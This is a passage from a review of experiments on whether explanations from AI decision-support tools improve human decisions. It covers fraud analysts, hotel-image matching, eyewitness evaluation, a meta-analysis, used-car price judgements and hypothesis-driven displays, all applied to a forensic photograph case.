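The denominator is the most the retailer could have earned from legitimate sales and the future business they bring. Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, of which eight are legitimate, and makes one mistake of each kind. The regret is (80 + 300) / 3,200, or 11.9%.

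Accuracy would be a poor measure here. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. That person would catch no fraud, and their regret would be about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
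|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
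| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster per payment, without a significant change in regret. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in the escalation rate from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the average time includes a ten-minute penalty for each escalation.

Explanations slowed the analysts down, and the delay was statistically significant for SHAP (16 seconds) and TreeInterpreter (14 seconds). No explanation significantly improved regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the explanations gave the analysts more to read without telling them anything new about the payment.

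These results come from only three analysts, though they were everyone at the partner organisation who did this work. They saw the explanations one method at a time, starting with SHAP and ending with the fake ones, so they may have got better at ignoring explanations over time.

The study may also have missed a real harm. Each condition had about 75 fraudulent payments. The analysts caught 49.3% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, but the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 16 points. The explanations may therefore have had no effect on the amount of fraud caught, or they may have reduced it considerably, which would matter far more than a 15-second delay.

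Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe that earlier study as having found a significant gain from explanations, and write that their own conclusions are drastically different. The two studies' results for explanations are fairly similar. They differ mainly in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by nearly 6 in the second. The redesign changed several things at once, so it's hard to know which of them reversed the result.

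It is also unclear how far this applies to the van photograph. The fraud analysts could already see the payment data, and the explanation only showed them which parts had influenced the model. An image analyst cannot see a photograph's compression history or measure its grain by eye, so a breakdown by module would provide evidence that the combined score hides, which is a better reason to expect a benefit. But the fairest test of the explanation itself would give both groups the four module results and show only one group how much each contributed to the score.

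### Identifying hotel rooms

TraffickCam is a search tool that helps analysts investigating human trafficking identify the hotel room in a photograph, such as one from an online advertisement. It returns a ranked list of similar pictures, and the user decides which of them show the same hotel. This task is similar to an examiner's comparison of a trace with candidates from a database.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 people on a college campus to use the tool. Some, chosen at random, received a version with heatmaps showing which parts of two pictures contributed most to their similarity score. Each person tried to identify the hotels in two easy and two hard photographs, and submitted a ranked list of answers. A list scored 1 if the correct hotel came first, 1/2 if it came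 second, and 0 if it was missing.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Score, easy photographs | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Score, hard photographs | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time, easy photographs | 98 s | 119 s |
| Time, hard photographs | 162 s | 180 s |
| Confidence on hard photographs (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.03 |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Almost everyone got the easy photographs right, so those could not have shown a benefit. For the hard ones, the published standard errors are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 0.1 to a gain of about 0.2, so the experiment rules out a very large benefit but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

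The analysis also excluded nine people, including seven who had access to the heatmaps but never opened them. This left 26 people without heatmaps and 19 with them. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, since those who ignore an optional feature may differ from those who use it. It also leaves out the fact that about a quarter of the people who could have used the explanations chose not to, which matters in practice.

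Two examples in the paper suggest why heatmaps might not help much. In one pair of pictures from different hotels, the heatmap highlights the decorative scarves across the beds, which led the system to rate the rooms as similar. A closer look shows that the stripes on the scarves differ, and so do the lamps outside the highlighted area. In a pair from the same hotel, the heatmap highlights the headboard and lamps, but matching artwork elsewhere in the room is further evidence of a match. In both cases, a person who looked only at the highlighted areas would miss some of the useful evidence, because it is in areas that had little influence on the system.

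People also used the heatmaps differently depending on how well they understood image search, which Wazzan and colleagues judged from each person's written description of how such a search works. The more knowledgeable people did significantly better on the hard photographs, but opened the heatmaps about half as often (4.2 times versus 7.9). Several of them used a heatmap to check a match they had already found, and one wrote of using it "to confirm my thoughts". Using heatmaps this way could hide an error as easily as expose it. The more knowledgeable people were also less confident with heatmaps, although they did no worse.

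### Judging an eyewitness

In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a task closer to police work. People tend to doubt a confident witness who says "I remember his eyes" more than an equally confident witness who says "I remember him". The experiment tested whether AI advice could remove this bias.

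The 1,010 participants saw a witness's choice from a police lineup and the witness's statement, and rated how likely the choice was to be correct. One group had no AI help. A second group saw the AI's estimate of that likelihood, and a third saw the same estimate with a graphical explanation. The fourth used a version designed to make people think before accepting the AI's advice.

The AI removed the bias only among participants who considered it very useful. A summary for practitioners, Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, adds that the bare estimate was more effective than either of the more elaborate versions, but gives no figures for that comparison.

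The result is also about bias rather than accuracy. Someone who believed every witness equally would show no bias but couldn't tell a reliable witness from an unreliable one. The AI's estimates were all between 63% and 86%, so the experiment didn't test how people react when an AI's estimate indicates that a witness is probably wrong.

A later experiment did measure accuracy. In *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, Kelso (2024) reports that AI help made people better at distinguishing correct identifications from incorrect ones, except when the witness had relied on a feeling of familiarity. *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications* (Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2025) is the full paper. The result is encouraging for AI advice in general, but the reported gain is relative to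 no help, so it does not show that explaining the advice improves accuracy.

### What the average experiment finds

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, people chose between set answers, and researchers measured their accuracy, or how often they chose correctly. Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's results vary. If the standard deviation of accuracy were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would be a gain of five percentage points.

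Explained AI advice improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants), but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice unexplained (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). In the example above, the explanation would add slightly less than one percentage point. A person with explained advice will do better than a person with unexplained advice about 52 or 53 times in 100. A smaller 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles found a similar effect that was not statistically significant.

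Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, the chance that its methods had distorted the result. Typical problems were poor reporting of how researchers had assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants after assignment, as in the hotel study. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The interval for the low-risk experiments ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so they are consistent with no benefit. Only four experiments had a high risk, but leaving them out reduced the overall effect to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant.

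When Haag compared explained advice with no help, the low-risk experiments showed a somewhat larger effect than the others (0.62 against 0.37), so the same pattern did not appear. The benefit of AI advice therefore looks solid, but the evidence that explaining it adds further benefit comes partly from weaker studies.

The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Explanations that showed how much each input contributed, the group that module-level explanations belong to, had an effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for showing similar examples and −0.02 for showing what would have changed the answer. These differences could easily be due to chance.

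Effects in particular settings can be larger than this small average. Senoner and colleagues, for example, found that heatmaps improved the overall performance of both factory workers and radiologists, although only the factory workers overruled more of the wrong predictions. Haag found moderate variation between experiments, but five unusual results accounted for most of it. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that explanations usually add little in tasks like those in these experiments. However, few if any of those tasks involved an analyst who had several hours, could request the original file and could choose further tests.

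The small size of the effect also explains why small studies keep producing conflicting results. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, compared with about 60 for an effect of 0.52. No forensic laboratory employs that many analysts. Researchers can instead have each analyst judge many cases under every condition, as in the fraud studies. Haag excluded such designs because what people learn under one condition can affect how they perform under the next. The fraud studies are therefore separate evidence from the meta-analysis, and they support the same conclusion.

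### Good ratings and good decisions

Researchers who study deepfake explanations often ask people, or another AI model, whether an explanation is good. This is cheaper than running an experiment with analysts, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation improves their decisions.

In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) trained a detector that can write its reasons before giving an answer. Users rated the reasons from 1 to 5 on whether the flaws they described were really in the picture. The detector's reasons averaged 3.57, while explanations written by people averaged 3.83. Separately, Google's Gemini model compared the detector's reasons with human descriptions of the same 40 pictures and found no overlap for 7.5% of the pictures.

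These are reasonable checks on whether the text matches the picture. But a high rating would not show that the explanation helps readers make better decisions, because an explanation can correctly describe a blemish in an authentic photograph. No one in the study judged whether a picture was fake both with and without the explanation.

The ratings also don't reflect a drawback that the same paper reports. When the detector gave its answer directly, it scored a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real picture 93.5% of the time. When it wrote its reasons first, this fell to 81.6%. Its stated probability also moved close to 0% or 100% in almost every case, so an analyst who switched on the explanations would lose the warning that a case was uncertain.

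In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) also measured preferences. They built a collection of a million real and manipulated images with written explanations, and asked people to compare the detailed explanations with ones written by human annotators. People preferred the generated explanations 61.8% of the time and the human ones 30.0%. However, the models that wrote the generated explanations had also received the original image, the editing instruction and a list of the differences, whereas an analyst with a disputed photograph needs an explanation from a system without that information. The preference supports using the collection to train and test such systems, but it is little evidence of how well they would work in a real case.

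In the second fraud study, analysts gave higher ratings with LIME than with the score alone, but they did not make better decisions. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the available information as high quality 54% of the time with the score alone and 68% of the time with LIME. But LIME also had the highest regret of any condition, at 11.6%. The difference in regret was not statistically significant, so LIME may not have made decisions worse.

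The analysts rated random or irrelevant explanations much lower than real ones, so they could recognise a bad explanation. But their decisions were about as good with the bad explanations as with the real ones. The ratings seem to have measured how sensible an explanation looked, which had little to do with whether it improved their decisions.

Preferences can also change between studies. The same three analysts had liked LIME least in the first experiment, where one feature appeared in almost 90% of its explanations. The reversal may have occurred because the questions differed between the two studies and ratings in the second tended to rise as the experiment went on. Even so, the reversal is a good reason for an office not to choose a display just because its analysts prefer it.

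Module-level explanations are mainly used to help an analyst choose what to check, but the fraud, hotel and eyewitness studies did not test whether explanations led people to better checks. The hotel study logged which pictures people inspected, but didn't measure whether the heatmaps had directed them to more useful ones. The second fraud study let analysts escalate a payment to a senior analyst, but Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst would always be right, so they did not test whether the analysts had escalated the right payments for the right reasons.

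A more direct experiment would use files in which the researchers know that one module is wrong. Some analysts would see the combined score and the module results, and others would also see how much each result contributed to the score. The researchers could record which module each analyst checked first and whether the check improved the final report. An explanation could help in this test even if it added nothing when people had to answer immediately.

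### What analysts ask for

Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three fraud analysts after the experiment. The analysts commonly asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the payment data, or compare with how they and their team normally made decisions. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments. One asked for all the important information on a single screen, because scrolling through a payment took time.

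Two people used the same explanations in quite different ways. One said that if an explanation didn't make sense, they stopped using the explanations, which made them much faster. The other read the explanations carefully and double-checked them, but expected to speed up if they came to trust them. An average of the two would describe neither well, and a larger team would probably include both habits.

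The analysts also said they normally get regular feedback, including examples of payments they got wrong. They got none during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following. Image analysts may never get such feedback from real cases, but an office could partly compensate by mixing test files with known histories into their work and telling them how they did.

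Different users may also need different amounts of detail. In the evaluation by Narang and colleagues, people preferred the detailed explanations for technical users by 73.9% to 7.5%, but slightly preferred the simple ones for general users, by 46.5% to 38.3%. The simple version gives a single reason why an image looks manipulated, which may suit a member of the public. But an analyst who read only that version for the van photograph would learn about the difference in grain and not that the compression history contradicts it.

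These requests are useful for deciding what to test, but they are statements of preference. Neither fraud study tested a display based on the analysts' requests. The request for easier verification has the most support from other experiments, in which people caught more wrong answers when they could compare them with source material. The request for a record of past accuracy would be fairly easy to meet, because a laboratory that has measured each module's likelihood ratio already has most of the data.

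## What changes when people see evidence on both sides or disagreement between modules?

The explanations in the fraud and hotel experiments gave reasons for a single score. A module-level explanation also shows whether the modules agree, and an analyst could reasonably treat disagreement as a warning that the combined score needs checking. Some researchers propose leaving out the combined verdict and showing people only the evidence for and against each possible answer. The experiments on both ideas mostly involved lay people, and none involved forensic analysts.

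### Used-car prices with the parts hidden or shown

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a module-level explanation. Its 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Each participant used advice from an AI to judge whether the asking prices in 16 adverts were reasonable or too high.

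The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, assessed every advert three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict from the third assessment. Half also saw the separate photograph and specification verdicts, which correspond to modules. Short written explanations went to half of the people who saw the separate verdicts and half of those who didn't, which made four groups of 60 people.

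Three car experts decided the right answer for each advert without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers then chose adverts so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time both when the two separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Rejected the AI when it was wrong |
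|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Combined and separate verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The AI was right 75% of the time, and every group did worse. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

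Showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.28). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The last two columns show that people were more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right, when the separate verdicts were on screen. They followed correct advice more often (odds ratio 1.28) and rejected wrong advice less often (odds ratio 0.75).

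Explanations significantly raised accuracy in a preplanned one-sided test (odds ratio 1.16, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.33). People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

### Agreement persuaded people, but disagreement didn't warn them

The effect of the separate verdicts came from the adverts on which those verdicts agreed.

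| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Mishra and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the display would help most when the verdicts disagreed, because people would then see a conflict that the combined verdict had hidden.

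Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points on the adverts with agreement, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong:

0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8

The same display would have lowered people's accuracy if they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. A module-level explanation could therefore seem to help analysts when tested on easy files but lower their accuracy on difficult ones.

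It is less clear why disagreement had no effect. The display did not explain what a disagreement meant. Each separate explanation covered only the photographs or only the specifications, and the researchers had instructed the model not to mention any conflict in the combined explanation. The photograph verdict also tended to favour "reasonable", so people may have learned to expect it to differ. They may never have looked at the separate verdicts, but the experiment did not record whether they did. They may also have assumed that the combined verdict already took the conflict into account, although it came from its own run of the model and was not necessarily based on the separate verdicts on display.

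Mishra and colleagues propose three design changes, none of which they tested. The first is to show the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the persuasive effect of agreement. However, users would soon learn that a missing breakdown means the modules agree, and its absence could then be just as persuasive. Analysts would also lose the information they need to choose which check to run.

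The second proposal is to state how reliable the system is when its modules disagree. For the van photograph, the screen might show that the combined score was wrong in 30 of 100 test cases where the noise detector and the compression check conflicted. The laboratory would need to measure that rate, and might find, as in this experiment, that conflict made no difference.

The third, and probably the most useful, is to explain the conflict itself instead of presenting each side's case separately. For the van photograph, the explanation might point to the phone's automatic enhancement, which the analyst could then test. Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding each model's reasons to a notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance, so presenting two separate arguments may be worse than only reporting the disagreement.

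### When agreement is good evidence

The main limit of the car experiment is that agreement was uninformative by design. This isolated its persuasive effect, but agreement between independent forensic modules can be strong evidence.

Suppose two modules are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. Of 1,600 photographs, half of them manipulated, both modules will be right on about 900 and both wrong on about 100, and they will disagree on the other 600. They will therefore be right on 90% of the photographs they agree on, but each will be right on only half of those they disagree on. It would then make sense for people to follow the modules more readily when they agree.

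If the second module merely repeats the first, the two always agree but are still right only 75% of the time. The car experiment resembles this case because the same model produced the photograph and specification verdicts, so both could contain the same mistakes. Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they could not have discovered that agreement was uninformative. The experiment shows that people gave weight to agreement without evidence that they should. It cannot show whether they would learn to treat disagreement as a warning if it did predict errors.

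If the noise detector and the tampering map both respond to grain, their agreement about the van is weaker evidence than a user might infer from two green ticks on a screen. Grouping such modules under one heading would make the overlap visible, though none of these studies tested such a display.

### Separate advisers who disagree

People react to disagreement in some settings. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave lay participants in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants first predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They then read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and could change their answer. Each adviser was right in 70% of cases.

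These are the results for panels of three advisers:

| Task | Switched to the panel's answer: unanimous panel | Switched: split panel | Kept own correct answer against a wrong panel: unanimous | Kept own correct answer: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer that the majority opposed, but also less willing to accept the majority's answer when it was correct. On income, people switched from a wrong answer to the panel's correct one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was split.

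Unlike in the car experiment, agreement could be informative here. When all five advisers in the larger panels agreed, they were highly accurate, and people did well by agreeing with them, although unanimity also led many people to abandon correct answers. Advice from a panel split four to one improved accuracy on all three tasks, while advice from a panel split three to two made no significant difference on any. Unanimous and split panels occurred on different cases, and the unanimous cases may have been easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

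In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied a simpler kind of disagreement. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether people believed the second opinion came from another person or another AI.

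In the first experiment, over-reliance fell by more standard deviations than under-reliance rose. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which gave people many more chances to reject good advice, so the two effects could largely cancel out.

In a third experiment, 336 participants could choose whether to request a second opinion. In some cases, those who requested one over-relied on the AI less without under-relying on it more, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than a fully random comparison because Lu and colleagues compared people who had chosen to ask with similar people who never had the option. Still, the result suggests that a dissenting opinion is more useful to someone who already has doubts.

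In both of these studies, people had to weigh separate advisers themselves. In the car experiment, they also had a combined verdict, which may have seemed to settle the disagreement. If that explains the difference, a prominent combined score could discourage analysts from using the conflicts listed beneath it.

### The case for leaving out the recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that support for difficult decisions should not begin with an answer. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most explained AI advice resembles Bluster's, and Miller thinks it should resemble Prudence's more often.

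He calls the first approach recommendation-driven and the second hypothesis-driven. A recommendation-driven display shows the system's answer and the reasons for it. A hypothesis-driven display shows evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, and lets the person choose which to explore.

Miller's argument rests partly on research showing that experts tend to narrow the possibilities quickly by intuition and then look for evidence for and against each one. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation with reasons gives little help with that search, because it seldom includes evidence against the recommended answer or for the alternatives.

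A hypothesis-driven display for the van photograph might look like this:

| Result | Somebody pasted in the van | The phone enhanced an authentic picture | Authentic picture without enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain on the van differs from the wall | For | For | Against |
| Tampering map marks the van | For | For, if the map responds to grain | Against |
| Same compression history throughout | Against | For | For |
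| No trace of editing software | Weakly against | Weakly for | Weakly for |

The middle column adds the phone's automatic enhancement, which fits all four results. But the display is this helpful only if someone thought to include that column.

Miller intends this approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider, rather than for every task. He acknowledges that it will probably take more mental effort and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. When he described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but their preference is weak evidence of which friend would help them decide better.

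### Less over-reliance and more under-reliance

Le and colleagues tested the proposal with 302 lay participants who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI calculated weights of evidence from six features, such as the age of the house. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction it referred to. The third, hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction.

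| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score measures the gap between the probabilities people gave and what was true, so it penalises confident mistakes most. The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better score than either other group and took no longer. Since two groups never saw the AI's prediction, "over-reliance" for them means choosing the same wrong answer as the AI, and "under-reliance" means choosing a different answer when the AI was right.

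Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance as much as showing evidence for all three prices, but it increased under-reliance much more. People who were not shown the prediction often ignored the evidence, probably because they could not tell which price it supported.

The AI was wrong on six of the 12 houses, and this matters a great deal for the result. Compared with a recommendation, the hypothesis-driven display reduced over-reliance by 20.6 points and increased under-reliance by 6.6. The first change helps only when the AI is wrong, and the second does harm only when it is right. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and q is the share of rejected wrong answers that people replace with the right one, then

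change in accuracy = 20.6 × q × (1 − p) − 6.6 × p

In the most favourable case, every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right answer, so q is 1. The display then breaks even when

p = 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) = 0.76

So even in that case, the trade improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. With three possible prices, someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. If half of those rejections lead to the right price, the break-even point falls to 61%.

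When the only possible answers are "manipulated" and "authentic", rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one, so 76% would be the relevant figure. The calculation is a rough guide, because people might rely differently on a more accurate AI and because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. An office could still use the same method with its own results. It should measure p on the disputed files that reach an analyst, because a system that is right 95% of the time on routine files may be right much less often on those.

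Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He drew those individuals from a set of 20 cases, and the AI was right in 15 of them.

| What people saw | Brier score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 s |
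| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence for and against, opened on request | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, and the scores were noisy because each person made only four judgements. The results do not support the idea that evidence on request improved people's judgements, though they do not establish that it made them worse.

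The two experiments may not contradict each other. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, almost exactly the break-even point from the house-price experiment, so we would expect little difference even under the most favourable calculation. His participants also had to click to see the evidence, and only 62.6% of those in the last group opened it in every round. Analysts may similarly miss contradicting modules if they have to open four menus to find them.

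### Evidence that favours the wrong answer

Displaying both sides cannot help much when the evidence is misleading. In one house-price question, all the evidence on display supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

Le and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 95 people explained their choices in writing. People with the hypothesis-driven display mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups on ten of the 12 questions. This helped when the evidence was mixed. For one house, the evidence for low and medium prices was similar, and participants noticed that the choice was close and considered which features mattered most. When the evidence was one-sided and wrong, paying attention to it led them to the wrong price.

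The same thing could happen with the van photograph if a messaging app had left only the noise detector and the tampering map informative, and both were reacting to the phone's processing. A display with columns for "manipulated" and "authentic" would then show evidence on only one side. The case would look easy, but the analyst would have to question what produced the results, not just weigh them.

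Hiding the recommendation doesn't remove the system's influence here. When every price starts out equally likely, the AI's prediction is the price with the highest total weight of evidence. Anyone who adds up the rows can reconstruct that prediction, including when it is wrong.

### How much evidence people require

A display can also change which mistakes people make without much changing the total. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell two things apart and how much evidence they require before saying yes.

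Suppose two analysts each examine 100 manipulated and 100 authentic photographs. The first labels 69 of the manipulated photographs and 7 of the authentic ones as manipulated. The second labels 93 of the manipulated photographs and 31 of the authentic ones as manipulated. Both are right about 162 of the 200 photographs, but the second mislabels more than four times as many authentic ones.

The calculation uses the hit rate H, which is the share of manipulated photographs that the analyst reports, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of authentic ones. The function Z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes zero, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 93% about 1.5. Sensitivity, written d′, and the decision criterion, written c, are then

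d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Second analyst | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Both analysts are equally good at telling manipulated photographs from authentic ones, but the first has a higher criterion, meaning that this analyst requires more evidence before reporting manipulation. If 50 of every 1,000 photographs were manipulated, the first analyst would report about 67 of the 950 authentic ones as manipulated, and the second would report about 295.

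Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare the two kinds of display. Their paper opens with two imaginary forensic analysts, but the experiment used word puzzles. The 290 participants, all in the UK, decided whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. They completed ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. The simulated AI advice was right 70% of the time.

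Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The criterion did:

| What people saw | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven display, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

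All three displays with a recommendation led people to accept a theme on less evidence. The change was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation, and letting people explore alternatives did not prevent it. For the first analyst in the example, a change of −0.34 would raise the number of manipulated photographs they report from 69 to 80, and false accusations from 7 to 12.

A lower criterion can be an improvement, although Benk and Miller call this change a hidden bias. Participants without AI were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16, so they missed many themes that were present. In a forensic office, however, there is a risk that the display could change the standard of proof without anyone deciding to do so.

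The advantage of the hypothesis-driven display is also uncertain. People's criterion with this display did not differ significantly from the criterion without AI, but it was only 0.10 higher than with a plain recommendation. The standard error on each comparison with no AI was 0.06, so the 0.10 gap between the two displays could be due to chance. People also took longer with the hypothesis-driven display, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

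Benk and Miller write that experts were just as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were lay participants who knew more about the task. These participants had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the criterion. The result is a reason to test whether training protects forensic analysts, but it does not show that training fails to protect them.

### Tests with professionals

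*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed the development of a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, the developers found that technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the hospital's clinicians. The clinicians were willing to trust a prediction once a simple graph let them examine it and compare it with their own assessment. This agrees with Miller's view that experts want to test an answer against their own reasoning. But only three clinicians and nine infants took part, and the study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians' trust was justified.

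A larger experiment with professionals gives little support for leaving out recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 doctors and other clinicians who treat severe injuries. In 12 simulated emergencies, the clinicians decided under time pressure whether a child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had either no AI help, a display that organised the patient's information and marked abnormal signs, or the same display followed by a recommendation. The recommendations were wrong a quarter of the time.

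The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high when the AI display gave information and a recommendation as without AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement (0.79 to 1.98). The two AI displays did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation itself helped.

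The timing of the answers adds to that doubt. Recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of decisions the clinicians had already chosen their final answer by then. Of these early answers, 64% were correct in the recommendation condition and 55% in the information condition, although the displays had been the same until then. Some of the apparent benefit must therefore have come from something other than reading the recommendation, such as chance.

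The information display also did not show evidence for and against each treatment, so it was only a partial test of Miller's proposal. Miller had in mind decisions that people have time to explore, but these clinicians worked against a countdown. An analyst with several hours and access to the original file is closer to the user he describes.

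## How do examiners come to over-trust a system's output?

The experiments closest to forensic casework use faces and fingerprints, which examiners compare with the help of a computer's scores, verdicts or lists of candidates.

An examiner can reasonably give some weight to an accurate system. Problems arise when the system's output changes how the evidence looks to examiners, or which evidence they look at, without their noticing. A score, the order of a list and an explanation can each do this in a different way.

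### Scores change how similar two faces look

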